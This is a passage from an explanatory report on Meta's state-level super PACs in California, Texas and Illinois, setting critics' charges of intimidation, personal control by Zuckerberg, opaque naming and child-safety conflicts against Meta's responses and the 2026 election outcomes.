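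Meta's refunds began in July, before some of these retreats, so Meta cannot simply have been copying them. The federal defeats also don't show how Meta's state candidates did. Many of the losing candidates were Republicans in close races in a strongly Democratic year, and they might have lost even without AI money. California's tech-backed winners were mostly Democrats in Democratic districts, where the national swing could not hurt them. Voters were hostile to data centers in both settings. On election day they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, where they voted on the data centers themselves rather than on a candidate with a party and a record.

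## What critics said and how Meta answered

Most criticism of Meta's committees from named sources appeared between September 2025 and April 2026, before anyone knew how the committees' candidates would do in November or that Meta would take back $25 million. It came mainly from AI safety groups, campaign-finance groups and a few state legislators. Meta rarely answered a particular charge and usually repeated its argument against a patchwork of state laws.

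### Favorable treatment and fear

Tiffany Muller, president of the Democratic-aligned campaign-finance group End Citizens United, told Lee that technology companies' money in Texas lets them effectively buy favorable treatment from legislators and discourages officeholders from opposing the industry. Muller said spending on the scale seen in Texas can be very effective in legislative races, especially in small media markets.

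Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that educates the public about advanced AI. In a September 2025 opinion piece in Capitol Weekly, *Big Tech’s $200M AI power grab is bad for California—and America*, he wrote that the industry's super PACs, including both of Meta's, were meant to "punish those who dare to speak out against technology companies". He later told Lee that the companies fight every limit because a rule is hard to reverse once it passes.

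Sacha Haworth, executive director of the Tech Oversight Project, told Nguyen that legislators worry Meta will pay to help their opponents win, not that it will run ads praising Facebook in their districts. Haworth thought Meta and Leading the Future had timed their August announcements, near the end of California's legislative session, for "maximum intimidation".

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, agreed about the PACs' intent but denied that they worked. When TechCrunch asked about the new AI PACs in general, not only Meta's, he replied that wealthy companies use them to "try to intimidate elected officials", that the law allows it, and that such spending had "never really impacted" his own approach to policy. Politicians have an obvious reason to say this, but SB 53 did become law five weeks after Meta announced its California committee. A legislator with a less secure seat might have reacted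 differently.

Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, objected to all three new super PACs, Meta's two and Leading the Future. The two legislators lead a national task force on state AI policy. In a joint statement, they said that America wins on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses" (Jenkins, 2025, *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*).

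When Lee asked Meta about its spending in Texas, the company pointed to its earlier statement about electing candidates who embrace AI. In that statement, Meta defended the committees' goal but didn't address whether the money scares legislators. Meta's spokesperson Rachel Holland had told Axios that poorly written state proposals could hurt the United States in its AI race with China. Brian Baker, who helps run ATEP, said the country needed state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries". If Holland and Baker are right about the harm, discouraging such bills would benefit the public.

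Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led AI safety group, rejected that premise, saying that AI "is largely unregulated". Both sides exaggerate. Meta's figure of 1,100, which probably came from the government affairs firm MultiState, counts bills rather than laws. But Jenkins reports that the law firm Orrick listed 163 state laws that affect AI directly or indirectly.

Gandhi also compared the contest to David and Goliath. Encode's California PAC had about $120,000, while Meta gave its California committee $20 million, more than 160 times as much.

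Meta comes closest to answering the charge of buying favors in its policy on political contributions, where it promises to make no campaign contribution "with the expectation that Meta will receive something in return". It also says there that it supports candidates whose positions fit its policy views and business interests. The two statements are compatible, because a company can support people who already agree with it without striking a bargain. But the promise doesn't answer Haworth's complaint, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of Meta's money hasn't struck a bargain either. It is also unclear whether "campaign contribution" covers independent expenditures, which the law treats separately from gifts to candidates.

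The Illinois races offer some support for Muller's view that the money is meant to influence votes. According to Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*, none of the four Democrats Meta backed there had led efforts especially friendly or unfriendly to AI companies. Advocates told the publication that Meta was more interested in how the candidates would vote on Governor JB Pritzker's proposals, including the pause in data center tax incentives and several social media measures. That would help explain why Meta chose candidates with no record as allies, and it fits poorly with the idea that AI super PACs only back "kindred spirits". But the advocates were inferring Meta's motives, and only one of the four candidates won.

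There is less evidence that the spending frightened legislators into silence. Illinois lawmakers introduced many more AI bills in the 2026 session than before, months after Meta announced ATEP. State Senator Rachel Ventura proposed allowing class action lawsuits against AI developers. State Representative Daniel Didech sponsored a bill similar to SB 53 that would also make developers publish child safety plans and have outside auditors check them. In Texas, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, said the state could not be the "wild, wild West" and that data centers would have to supply their own power.

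In these examples, Meta's money did not stop legislators from proposing rules. It may have discouraged others, but bills that were never written leave no public record.

### Whose money and whose choices

Nguyen argued in The Verge in September 2025 that META California was essentially Mark Zuckerberg's personal super PAC, because Zuckerberg has voting control of Meta. Others soon repeated the charge in stronger language but with little new evidence. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge* called the committee a "personal campaign ATM", and Gizmodo's *Zuckerberg Gets a Personal Political Piggy Bank With Meta Super PAC* credited Nguyen's article.

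The argument depends on the fact that Meta's other shareholders bear part of the cost and cannot outvote Zuckerberg. Rick Hasen, an election-law professor at UCLA, contrasted Meta with Google, which has no single majority shareholder who can dictate what the company does. Elon Musk spent more than $235 million of his own money on the 2024 elections through personal super PACs. Hasen found it interesting that Zuckerberg, who could have done the same, used the company's money instead.

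Meta says it has checks on its political spending. A board committee made up entirely of independent directors oversees its policy on political contributions, and the company says executives' personal preferences don't influence what it gives. This oversight is a real but limited check, because Meta doesn't say that the directors approve each candidate, and Zuckerberg's votes largely determine who sits on the board. When Nguyen asked who would have the final say over which candidates to support, Meta said it would work that out once the super PAC was running. It gave the same answer about whether its own social media products would promote them.

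Hasen described the committee as a way for Zuckerberg to spend Meta's money on his personal political choices. Zuckerberg's voting control makes that possible, but the known spending looks more like an effort to protect Meta's business. Meta supported candidates in Texas, where it was planning a large data center, and in Illinois, where lawmakers were considering a social media tax. A chief executive without voting control could have defended the spending in both states to shareholders.

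Hasen also pointed out that nothing prevented Zuckerberg from using the committee for purposes other than electing pro-AI candidates. META California later did so when it donated in support of the housing bond, but OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the bond, so the donation is weak evidence of a personal agenda.

Nguyen also said Meta could run attack ads against candidates who favor AI but whose policies would help its competitors. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the AI safety group Palisade Research, said Meta had released AI models openly and, if it continued to do so, might want different rules than its competitors do, to suit that strategy.

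No such attack is publicly known. All reported spending on candidates by META California and ATEP's arms supported a candidate rather than opposing one. Meta even joined Google in funding California Leads. Meta seems more likely to clash with Google and Apple over children's access to apps, because the law Meta wants would impose a new duty on them.

### Neutral names and ads about other subjects

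The Tech Oversight Project said in the autumn of 2025 that the industry's lobbyists, ads and new super PACs in Sacramento were "designed to muddy who’s speaking for whom". It compared them with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's $260 million super PAC in 2024, whose ads didn't mention cryptocurrency. The comparison fits the only Meta ad in Texas whose content the press described, which was about taxes and education. The names of Meta's committees don't help voters much either. The American Technology Excellence Project's name mentions technology, but the name Making Our Tomorrow doesn't indicate any industry or issue.

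Meta did, however, announce both committees publicly, and filings in Texas and Illinois name it as the source of the money. In at least one race, this allowed an opponent to tell voters about Meta's role, which the committee's name did not reveal. Demi Palecek, who ran against Adam Braun for an Illinois House seat, attacked Braun over support from Making Our Tomorrow and from gambling interests. According to The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from MAGA billionaire” Zuckerberg*, Palecek's campaign tied the money directly to Zuckerberg.

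Transformer reports that other opponents in Illinois state races also drew attention to technology money, and that some candidates publicly tried to distance themselves from it. Candidates can condemn an independent expenditure but can't refuse it, because the group paying for it doesn't need their permission. This makes it hard to tell which candidates wanted Meta's help. The main news reports on the committees quote no lawmaker who welcomed the help, but a candidate in a close race has little reason to thank Meta publicly.

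Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that the Illinois losses would make candidates "think twice about accepting this support". After the first two super PACs launched, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, had said that the industry could buy as many super PACs as it liked but "can’t buy trust". A February 2026 poll in Illinois, commissioned by two groups that favor AI regulation, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, found that 59 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of independents wanted more regulation of major technology companies.

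The poll supports the view that Meta's name could hurt a candidate, but it doesn't show that many voters would change their vote over it. Transformer itself cautioned that Illinois doesn't have many people who vote on AI alone.

Filings also show who paid for an ad but not why. A Texan who looked up the ad for Kelly Hancock could have learned that Meta paid for it, but not that Meta had an interest in the state's data center rules. Critics are right that voters don't learn the sponsor's purpose from such ads. The best defense is that campaigns normally talk about what voters care about, whatever the sponsor wants, which reasonably explains why the ads work but is compatible with the criticism.

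Common Dreams, one of the outlets that wrongly reported that Meta was spending on congressional races, quoted Reed Showalter, a Democratic candidate for the US House in Illinois. Showalter responded to the news by warning against "corrupt politicians bought by Big Tech". Because Meta's committees spend on state races, his complaint applies to them only as a general objection to corporate money in politics.

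### Children's safety and the courts

Meta's critics also object that the company is helping to elect people who will write the rules on children's use of its products. Nguyen noted that when META California launched, Meta was already facing strong criticism over reports that it had suppressed research on children's safety online. The Tech Oversight Project linked the committees to AB 1064, a California bill meant to make AI chatbots safer for children, and said Meta had created ATEP "explicitly to target bills like these".

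That claim goes too far, because ATEP does not work in California. META California was the more relevant committee but, as with SB 53, it could influence AB 1064 only as a warning that Meta might spend money in elections. TechNet, a trade group that Meta belongs to, acted more directly by running ads against the bill. It also reported spending about $200,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025. Newsom vetoed the bill that October.

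Meta has a broader conflict of interest, because state laws can cost it far more than it spends on elections. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion after a jury found 43 million violations, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta to pay $25B in New Mexico case over misleading Facebook users*. Meta plans to appeal. The case concerned misleading claims about privacy and hate speech, not children's safety. The penalty is almost 400 times what Meta gave its two committees in 2025, so even a small chance of more favorable state laws could be worth that spending. Meta also faces lawsuits over young people's use of social media. Stonelake (2026), a former Meta director who is suing the company, pointed to another social media addiction trial that month in the newsletter *October 2026*.

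Meta says it wants to protect young people. It points to Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact teenagers and what they see, and to its proposal that app stores verify ages and get parents' approval. The proposal is a genuine safety measure, but it would not restrict the algorithms that choose what teenagers see on Instagram. Illinois lawmakers were considering limits on such algorithms when Meta supported four candidates for the state House.

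This is the best evidence for the critics' argument, since those candidates could have voted on rules for Meta's apps. There is no comparable evidence that Meta tried to influence the lawsuits through its committees. None of the candidates the committees are known to have supported was running for attorney general or judge, the officials who bring and decide such cases. Several of the four Illinois Democrats had publicly supported stricter social media rules, so relying on them to block the limits would have been a considerable risk for Meta.
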